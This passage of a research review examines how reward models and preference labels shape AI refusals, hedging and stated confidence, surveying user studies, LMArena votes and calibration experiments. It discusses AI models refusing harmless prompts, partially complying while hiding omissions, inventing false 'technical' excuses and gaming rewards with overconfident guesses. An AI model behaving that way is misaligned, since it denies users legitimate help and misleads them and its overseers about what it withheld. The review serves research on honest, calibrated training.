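In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) provides the closest evidence on users' behaviour, an estimate of how often a refusal ends a conversation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If chance alone determines which user gets the refusal, a difference in what the users do next is an effect of the refusal.

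Kireyev applied this to public logs of conversations with 15 models, and measured whether the user sent another message after the first response. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. One of these, for GPT-3.5, had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request, so continuing a conversation is not a sign of satisfaction.

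The method treats all refusals alike, whatever their wording. But Kireyev points out that it would work for any feature that varies by chance between responses to the same prompt, including hedging. A moralising tone also varies this way, so with enough data, researchers could use the same logs to test whether criticism drives users away or makes them try again.

Explaining a refusal seems to make users more satisfied with it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment on how users respond to refusals, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, participants were more satisfied with hallucinations, answers the model had made up, than with refusals, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which response was honest.

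### Five responses to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared ways of refusing in a controlled experiment. They wrote neutral-looking questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to check someone's academic achievements. The participant plays an employer verifying a candidate's education in the benign version, and someone who wants to get into a university's database without permission in the malicious one.

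GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question:

- A direct refusal declines and says no more.
- A refusal with an explanation also gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out the specifics.
- Full compliance answers the question.

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight responses on several seven-point scales. Half the participants saw full answers to the benign requests and refusals of the malicious ones, and the other half saw the reverse. The table gives the average difference in ratings from full compliance.

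| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance scored best among the refusals on every scale, with less than half the penalty of a direct refusal. The purpose participants were given made almost no difference by itself. The biggest factor was whether the response matched their expectations of how much the chatbot should share.

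People liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. This is unsurprising, because someone who wants to break into a database will be more satisfied with a chatbot that helps, so we can't decide from these ratings how a model should refuse. The ratings are more informative about benign users, who were refused despite having a legitimate reason to ask.

Zheng and colleagues then gave nine language models these questions and 440 others that sound harmful but can be innocent in context, without instructions about how to refuse. The models used a range of strategies and adjusted them when the prompt stated a motive. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used redirection most. Partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal, and when the prompt gave a malicious motive it was the rarest.

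The last part of the study covered five reward models and GPT-4o as an AI judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance lowest of the refusals, the opposite of what users preferred. Several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. Their rankings also differed. On the questions that sound harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

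Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance and push policies away from it. That is plausible, but the scorers may have had good reason to mark these responses down. Many of the questions seemed harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" or "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and a vague answer to a question like that is a bad answer. If the prompt reveals a malicious motive, a scorer might reasonably prefer a clear refusal to a half-hearted attempt.

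### Withholding without saying so

A more serious problem is that participants who liked the partially compliant responses were praising answers that hid that something was missing. Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write something that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and told it not to say that it was refusing part of the request or that the response had limits.

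Many survey participants seem not to have noticed how much the partially compliant responses left out. When rating how far the chatbot had complied, they scored direct refusals 4.18 points lower than full answers, but partial compliance only 1.34 points lower. They also rated partial compliance as the most transparent of the four types of refusal, slightly ahead of the one that openly declined and explained why. The survey had asked how transparent the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose, and the partially compliant responses revealed nothing about those decisions.

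Partial compliance was rated more transparent than an explained refusal only by participants with a benign motive. Relative to full compliance, they rated partial compliance 0.44 points lower and an explained refusal 0.99 points lower. Participants with a malicious motive rated partial compliance 1.44 points lower and an explained refusal 1.22 points lower. One explanation is that satisfied people give higher ratings on everything, since transparency and satisfaction were closely correlated across the study. But a hidden omission would also harm benign users most. An employer who gets a few general remarks about academic records may assume there is nothing more to know. If the chatbot had said it was leaving out the details, the employer could have called the university.

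Under the developers' own published rules, the wording of a refusal is a matter of honesty as well as helpfulness. The rule against lies by omission in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec doesn't require a model to give out dangerous details, but knowing that the model left something out will often change how a user understands the rest of the answer.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, allows Claude to decline all or part of a task and doesn't always require it to give reasons. But Claude should be open about declining, and passing off a watered-down answer as a real attempt counts as dishonesty. A rewriter that removes the reason for a refusal may therefore stay within these rules, but removing the statement that Claude is declining breaks them.

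The experiment doesn't show that users would dislike an honest version, because none of the five strategies combined the same general information with a statement that specifics were left out. Redirection came closest and did worse, but it also gave different information, so its lower ratings could be due to the content, the open refusal or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to add a sentence such as "I've left out the exact steps because they could be misused" to half of the partially compliant responses.

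Labeling those two versions a tie would teach the reward model that it doesn't matter whether a response admits to withholding something, even though they would look like a perfect style-swapped pair. They contain the same help and differ by only one sentence.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has trained its models on a related idea since GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness of training models to either comply or refuse. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance in two ways, one that sounded technical and one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the technical version in full and refused the other with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

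Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. One score, s, measures how well the response keeps to the safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

The wording of a refusal directly affects its reward when the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. General guidance with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.60. If the reward depended only on whether the model had correctly refused, a curt refusal would earn as much as a helpful one. Wording also affects the reward directly when developers write explicit rules for refusal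 style and reward responses that follow them.

A response is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it supports the user's goals in another way, such as through relevant alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". In response to the technical version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 named the kinds of detail it wouldn't give and said they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This response refuses openly and still gives a lot of help. Cutting it to its first sentence would keep the refusal but remove the reason and all of the alternatives.

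However, the reward doesn't guarantee this openness. Transparency is part of indirect helpfulness, but a response gets a high helpfulness score if it is either directly or indirectly helpful. General guidance that seems to answer the question could therefore score well without mentioning what it leaves out. The safety score wouldn't penalize this omission, because it measures compliance with the content policy. To discourage undisclosed omissions, OpenAI would have to penalize them in the helpfulness score or rely on other parts of its training.

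Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer than the other on requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful when it stayed within the policy. The graders assessed safety and helpfulness, so the results don't show how often the model told users it was holding something back.

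*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal more explicit. It changes a model's internal activity as the model writes, aiming to preserve a clear refusal and add an explanation and constructive alternatives. This avoids hidden omissions but gives up some of the partial help that a safe completion can provide.

### How people vote on refusals

Many preference pairs come from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model cites a lack of ability or information. It also identified responses with a disclaimer, which mention a concern or limitation but still attempt the task.

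| Type of response | Wins overall | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even normal answers win only 36% of the time because ties are common. The overall figure for ethical disclaimers is high partly because it includes comparisons with outright refusals, so the last column is a fairer measure. It suggests that voters penalize being open about a concern far less than refusing. In Pasch's example, a response says that it doesn't encourage gambling and then provides the betting formulas. The result is encouraging, but because that response is nearly a full answer, it doesn't show how voters would treat one that openly leaves something out.

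After adjusting for the models, response length and similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 37 points and a technical one by 21. The two kinds usually answer different prompts, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of rewording. People may accept "I don't have access to live prices" because it's true. But a reward model trained on these votes could learn that technical reasons are better in general. It would then score "I don't have that information" above "I won't help because someone could get hurt" for the same dangerous request, and the policy would learn to make a false excuse. Labeling such pairs as ties would remove the reward for lying, but would also teach the reward model to score a true reason no higher than a false one.

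Wording also made a difference among ethical refusals. Refusals one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and those one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt won 1.6 points more often. Length had no clear effect for technical refusals. Longer ethical refusals probably won more often because they contain reasons and alternatives, though Pasch measured only their length. If so, length is partly a proxy for helpfulness, and a developer who trains a reward model to ignore length should check that it still scores an informative refusal higher than a curt one.

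Voters also had some reason to dislike refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. People are evidently more forgiving when the reason for refusing is obvious, but most still did not vote for the refusal. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts, 11% on flagged ones, and 15–17% on those flagged as hate speech or illegal activity.

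Users may also tolerate a model that refuses often if its other answers are good. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, another analysis of LMArena data, found that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones but also have larger market shares and give higher-quality responses.

### Voters, annotators and AI judges

How strongly a reward model penalises refusals depends on whose choices it learns from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complicated data into a small number of recognisable features, on the differences between paired responses. They then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

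On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues checked the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests that had lost to unsafe answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preference was reversed, and responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 points less often. Developers often combine such datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about the same behaviour.

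Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the LMArena votes. It chose correctly on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, accuracy rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other tasks. This correction concerned the first of the three layers, whether to refuse at all, and would not by itself teach the model which reason to give or how to phrase it.

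*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), a second paper on Chatbot Arena, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A developer who replaces users' votes with an AI judge's therefore weakens the incentive to invent technical excuses, but may strengthen the incentive to refuse on moral grounds. If the judge also rates highly the criticism that tends to come with those refusals, the policy could unintentionally become more preachy.

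Pasch calls this a moderation bias, but it's not clear whether the judges or the users are wrong. A user who wanted instructions for something harmful will vote against any refusal, however well written, while the judge has no stake in the answer. For the many harmless prompts that models refused, the users are probably right. A fair test would compare users and judges only on requests that a model ought to refuse, and would vary the reason for refusing and the phrasing separately.

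Even a good judge would struggle to tell whether a vague answer comes from a policy that is withholding details or from one that lacks them, because the text can be identical in both cases. The judge could reliably distinguish the two only if the response stated why the details were missing.

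## What does a reward model learn when these attributes are swapped in training?

The effect of training a reward model on a style-swapped pair depends on both the rewrite and the label. For hedges, a three-coefficient formula is enough to work out the effect of each labelling scheme. The model can learn when to reward a hedge only if the labels depend on whether the answer is correct.

### A reward with three coefficients

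Suppose a reward model's score depends only on whether an answer is correct (K = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and whether it is hedged (H = 1 if it is, 0 if not). Apart from a constant, any such score has the form

r = aK + bH + dKH

Adding a hedge changes the score of a wrong answer by b and that of a right answer by b + d, so d measures how much the hedge's effect on the score depends on whether the answer is correct.

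| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and plain | a |
| Correct and hedged | a + b + d |
| Wrong and hedged | b |
| Wrong and plain | 0 |

These scores fall in the desired order, from top to bottom, when 0 < b < −d < a. A hedge then raises the score of a wrong answer and lowers the score of a right one, but a hedged right answer still scores higher than a hedged wrong one.

The rewards that Guo and colleagues used to train an "uncertain" marker fit this pattern. Relative to a plain wrong answer, they give a = 7, b = 2 and d = −3.5. Their results suggest that a policy can learn to hedge selectively if it is rewarded for doing so, though the reward came from checking answers against a key, not from a learned reward model.

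### What each label teaches

A style-swapped pair contains the same answer twice, so aK cancels. The hedged version outscores the plain one by b if the answer is wrong and by b + d if it is right. Suppose the hedged version wins a share f of the pairs, whatever the answer, and a tie counts as half a win. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when

σ(b) = f and σ(b + d) = f

which makes b and b + d both equal to ln(f / (1 − f)). The desired order needs b to be positive and b + d to be negative, so no choice of f can produce it.

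| Label on every pair | What the reward model learns | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | b = 0 and d = 0 | Correctness alone |
| Plain is better | b and b + d both negative | Dropping every hedge |
| Hedged is better | b and b + d both positive | Hedging everything |
| Plain is better if right, hedged if wrong | b positive, b + d negative | Hedging wrong answers only |

The last scheme works only if the reward model can recognise right answers to some extent. The scheme also needs ordinary pairs in which a hedged right answer is preferred to a hedged wrong one, because the model can't learn from swapped pairs that −d should stay below a.

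"Plain is better" labels do not limit how negative b and b + d can become. Once the penalty for hedging a right answer exceeds a, a plain wrong answer scores higher than a hedged right one. Skywork-Llama ranked most of the mathematics answers in Fein and colleagues' test this way.

Ties would improve a reward model like that, but perhaps unevenly, because developers often build them by editing the preferred response, which is usually the correct one. Suppose hedging lowers every answer's score by two points, so b = −2 and d = 0, and all the ties use right answers. Each training step changes b and d by the same amount, so training ends at b = −1 and d = 1. Hedging then has no effect on a right answer's score but still lowers a wrong answer's score by one point. A real network may apply more or less than half of the correction to wrong answers, but nothing in these ties would make it apply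 all of it.

CROME's ties have a different effect because they pair answers with an irrelevant question. Srivastava and colleagues want the model to reward bullet points, for instance, only when the content is relevant. If K stands for relevance, these ties push b towards zero but don't constrain d, so a hedge in a relevant answer can still affect the score.

A tie label also discards evidence, since the hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were wrong more often than the plain ones. A reward model that can't check an answer could treat hedging as a sign of error when choosing among finished responses. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy could learn to delete its hedges, which would raise the score without making any answer more accurate. Ties therefore make more sense for a reward model that trains a policy than for one that only selects responses.

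### What a policy does when hedges earn nothing

If a reward model scores the hedged and plain versions of an answer equally, the standard training objective doesn't favor changing how often a policy hedges that answer. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results. The odds of the hedged version against the plain one therefore change by a factor of exp(difference in score/β), which is 1 when the scores are equal.

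This preserves good hedging habits only while nothing else in the reward favours one version. If β is 0.02, a reward difference of 0.05 points multiplies the odds of the favoured version by about 12. A slight preference for short responses could therefore remove most of a policy's hedges, and a reward that ignores calibration would not offset that preference.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning offers some evidence about this situation, because it commonly rewards only correct answers, so r = aK. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), this training often makes calibration worse, since a confident guess scores no lower than an honest admission of doubt. Adding a Brier score for the model's stated confidence improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. Guo and colleagues' reward for numerical confidence is equivalent, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier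 loss. If these results carry over to hedges, calibration could drift even with perfect tie labels.

### Refusals that lose their help or their reason

If a rewriter is asked to make a refusal less apologetic and cuts it to a single sentence, it may remove both the apology and a useful suggestion, such as that a lawyer could ask a court for the messages the user wanted. Labelling the two versions as a tie teaches the reward model to give no extra reward for the suggestion, so any pressure towards brevity will then remove it. Labelling the short version as better directly teaches the model to prefer curt refusals. Labelling the long version as better rewards the suggestion, but also any lecture or stock offer of help that comes with it.

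When a swap removes a sentence from a refusal, the right label depends on what that sentence said, just as the right label for a hedge depends on the answer. Suggesting an alternative is valuable if it meets the user's need, so a referral to a lawyer may help someone getting divorced but not someone who has forgotten their own password. A reason is valuable if it is true, so labels that favour refusals with reasons, without checking them, would reward invented reasons as much as real ones.

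The damage can spread to other responses. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for an apology and 1.5 for a useful alternative, and a rewriter deletes both. If the two versions are labelled a tie, the two values must add up to zero. Training lowers each by the same amount, so the apology ends at −0.5 and the alternative at 0.5. The reward model now penalises apologies and gives useful alternatives only a third of the credit it gave before, even in responses that were never part of a swapped pair. Training on other preference pairs would partly offset this, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

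### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on pairs that differ only in hedging and are labelled as ties, then measured the calibration of a policy trained with it. There may be no such study for refusal wording either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 works on removing biases from preference learning, and none had measured the trained policy's expressed confidence.

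CROME is the only method in the overview with a reported refusal rate. When choosing the best of several responses from a policy, CROME's reward model picked refusals of benign prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than an ordinary reward model did. The difference is small and concerns whether to refuse, not how to word the refusal.

Some developers do apply fixed rules to hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, counts expressions such as "possibly", "seems" and "about". Each one beyond a free allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges cut it by 39%. The rule is meant to stop the policy from gaming the judge by hedging everything, which "hedged is better" labels would encourage. Because the penalty is proportional, it takes more from good captions than from bad ones when the reward is positive. But a hedge can never raise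 the score of a wrong caption, and the rule penalizes "about" the same as "possibly", even though "about" changes the claim itself.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the correctness-dependent scheme. It builds preference pairs in which the preferred version expresses less confidence in individual claims that are wrong and more in those that are right. However, it trains the policy directly on these pairs, so it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from them.

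### Training against vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied how four reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 test pairs, using double rewriting as in RATE, and collected three human judgments per pair. They then measured how often a reward model favoured the version with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human majority. They call the second figure "miscalibration", but it is unrelated to expressed confidence.

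To reduce the biases, they took preference pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither response had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add it, and the preferred response remained the winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples added for lists and jargon, had the following effects, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

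| Feature | Change in how often reward models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

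The method worked well for vagueness and jargon, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement with people's choices rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often, so training them to favour either less could only move them away from people's choices. The same could easily happen with hedges, which most reward models already penalise too heavily.

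The vagueness result concerns how detailed a response is, so it isn't evidence about hedging. The rewriting prompt specified a "more general and high-level" response that touched on many aspects without much detail, and the reverse prompt specified a more precise and concrete one. Neither mentioned uncertainty. In the paper's example about exercise, the specific version explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one states, just as confidently, that exercise "supports health" and "enhances well-being". The finding about breadth also comes from a narrow domain. The test questions were mostly about research on language processing, and three of the researchers judged those answers themselves.

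The winner and loser in these pairs were also different responses to begin with, so the pairs are not strictly style swaps. This matters if a developer reuses the recipe for hedges. Suppose the preferred response is right and unhedged, and GPT-4o adds a hedge to a wrong one. The label is correct, because the right answer should win. But training widens the score difference, a − b, by raising a and lowering b equally. With enough such pairs, b becomes negative, and the reward model penalises hedges on wrong answers even though every label was correct.

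### Shorter responses and misplaced confidence

Correcting one feature can also change another, untargeted one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with Skywork-Llama as the reward model. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

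They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where each policy had to write a short factual answer and state the probability that the answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
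| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The heavier penalty made responses about a sixth shorter and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but on open questions the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

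The policy's main problem was that its stated confidence didn't fall with its accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this by saying that models often hedge and qualify when they are unsure, which makes their responses longer, so a length penalty discourages hedging. The reward model doesn't counteract this because it already prefers confident answers. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They measured stated probabilities rather than hedges, and they didn't check whether the reward model's preference for confidence affected the policy more once the penalty was in place. Shorter responses might also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room to work out an answer. The experiment covers one policy,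 one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The same problem may affect refusals. In work that Lamparth and colleagues review, Miao and colleagues (2025) also trained policies with a length penalty, and the reward exploitation that remained late in training took the form of overcautious refusals. This finding is based on examples, without a comparison to refusals by an unpenalised policy.

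### Why a benchmark can miss the change

A standard reward-model benchmark would not have revealed the loss of calibration, because it scores a fixed set of responses, while training changes which responses the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a benchmark can be completely uninformative about the outcome. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, the correction and the benchmark results are the same in all four, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of every response. The correction succeeds in two cases and lowers quality in the other two. In each pair, one case also has a side effect.

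The result comes from correlations in the policy's own responses. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, expressed confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and a correction removes length. In the simplified setting of the proof, with β = 1, the correction changes average confidence by the negative of the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. If that correlation is −0.5, because the policy's confident responses tend to be shorter, confidence rises by half a standard deviation. Quality follows the same rule, so if its correlation with length is 0.3, it falls by 0.3 standard deviations. A benchmark made from other models' responses doesn't contain these correlations.

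The proof concerns corrections applied to the reward function, but Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limit for corrections made through training data. For tie-labelled hedges, the obvious test would be whether the reward model scores hedged and plain versions of an answer equally. Even a perfect result would not show how often a policy trained with that reward model hedges, or on which answers.

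They also saw this problem in practice when they tested a published method that subtracts the part of the reward predicted by length. Across responses to many prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only the correlation within a prompt affects which response is chosen as best, and the chosen responses got worse for two of the five reward models. Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction did better when applied to length. It improved the chosen responses for four of the five models and made them worse only for the Allen Institute's.

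Benchmarks are still useful. Another study cited by Lamparth and colleagues compared ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for choosing the best of several responses and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A good score makes a good policy more likely, but it can't show that a correction for hedging has left calibration intact.

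### Does preference training itself harm calibration?

Preference training may cause some loss of calibration with or without swapped pairs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It attributes this partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always does better on average by guessing.

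*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found overconfidence after training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,000 preference pairs and testing it on 22,267 questions. It compared two methods that train a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores each response relative to its probability under the starting policy, while SimPO omits that comparison. SimPO produced the most overconfidence and the largest loss of accuracy. This fits the earlier argument that keeping a policy close to its starting point helps preserve its existing behavior when the reward doesn't.

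Other controlled experiments give weaker support. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, covering seven tasks. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to answers, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
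| Supervised, on example answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both did much worse than supervised training, but both reduced calibration error relative to the starting model, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which brings an overconfident model closer to calibration without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much calibration it had lost by then.

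Even a reward designed to encourage misplaced confidence had little measurable effect on calibration in one experiment. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Agreement earned 1 point, hedging 0.2 and contradiction −1, with up to 0.5 extra for words expressing certainty. After 750 steps, calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). Sahoo points out that the model was resistant to the planted answers before training, correcting them in two of three sampled prompts.

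Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the policy gave to options A to D, although the reward depended on the policy's wording. The policy could have learned to write "certainly" much more often without changing those probabilities, and this would still mislead a user who sees only the text.

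## How can training pairs vary confidence and refusal wording without erasing their meaning?

The simplest option is to leave hedges, boosters and refusal wording off the list of style attributes, and to build swapped pairs only for attributes such as length and emoji. This prevents rewriters from deleting a justified "probably" and tie labels from teaching a reward model to ignore one. But the reward model keeps whatever preference for confidence it already had, and the policy will learn that preference.

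### What remains if developers do nothing

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, measured this leftover preference with the test that Fein and colleagues later adapted. They took responses from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. They then compared copies of the same response that differed only in the rating. The reward models consistently scored copies with a rating of 7 to 10 higher than copies with a rating of 0 to 3, whether people had preferred or rejected the response.

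Policies showed the same tendency. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, they gave a wide range of confidence ratings before preference training and mostly very high ones afterwards.

A developer can run this comparison on their own reward model before choosing a more expensive option. The comparison needs no new labels. If the model gives the two copies similar scores, it is reasonable to leave the attribute alone.

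### Labels that depend on the answer

Leng and colleagues corrected the bias with the same appended ratings. From each ordinary preference pair they made four responses, giving both the preferred and the rejected response a high and a low rating. The loss for reward model R is

−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The reward model should therefore score the high-confidence copy of the preferred response above the low-confidence copy, and do the reverse for the rejected response. Each comparison is between copies of the same response, so it teaches the reward model when to reward confidence, but not which response is better. The method relies on the reward model's earlier training for that.

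With this design, every original pair contributes one comparison in which the high-confidence version is preferred and one in which it is rejected, so a reward model that couldn't tell good responses from bad would learn no general preference for confidence. If a developer instead labelled a policy's own answers, and 90% of them were right, nine pairs would favour confidence for every one against it.

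However, "preferred" doesn't mean "correct". In one of the mathematics datasets, the two responses often reach the same answer by different routes, so the reward model shouldn't be taught that the rejected one should sound unsure. For datasets that included quality scores, Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a large gap in quality. They took about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 datasets.

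They fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs and used them to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They call this method PPO-M. Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the rating from a response, scores what is left, and compares that score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

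r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. A response that scores 3 gets 3.8 if it states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 and 1.6.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning:

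| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.55 | 41% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward model and prompts asking for confidence | 0.55 | 0.52 | 44% |
| PPO-M | 0.40 | 0.58 | 47% |
| PPO-C | 0.35 | 0.49 | 45% |

Training with the uncorrected reward model made calibration worse, and both corrections more than reversed this. Scores on two tests of general conversation hardly changed. PPO-C had the lowest calibration error, but its AUROC was 0.49, so its stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues report better AUROC overall, though in their full results it rose on some datasets and fell on others.

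The two methods may have this weakness because they teach whether confidence should be high or low, but not how high or low. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in s, so the best rating is always 10 for an above-average response and 0 for a below-average one, even when a truthful rating would be 6. PPO-M compares only ratings of 7 to 10 with ratings of 0 to 3, so its pairs don't distinguish a 7 from a 10.

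An extension to direct preference optimisation did better. It adds the same two comparisons to the usual one between preferred and rejected responses. When Mistral 7B reasoned through school mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Further training on the same data without the confidence comparisons gave 0.35 and 0.60, so part of the gain came from the extra data.

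All of these results are for a confidence score on a separate line, which a script can add to or remove from any response. A "probably" in the middle of a sentence about a drug's side effects is harder to vary in isolation, and the reward model must also link it to the right claim.

### The same claims with different confidence

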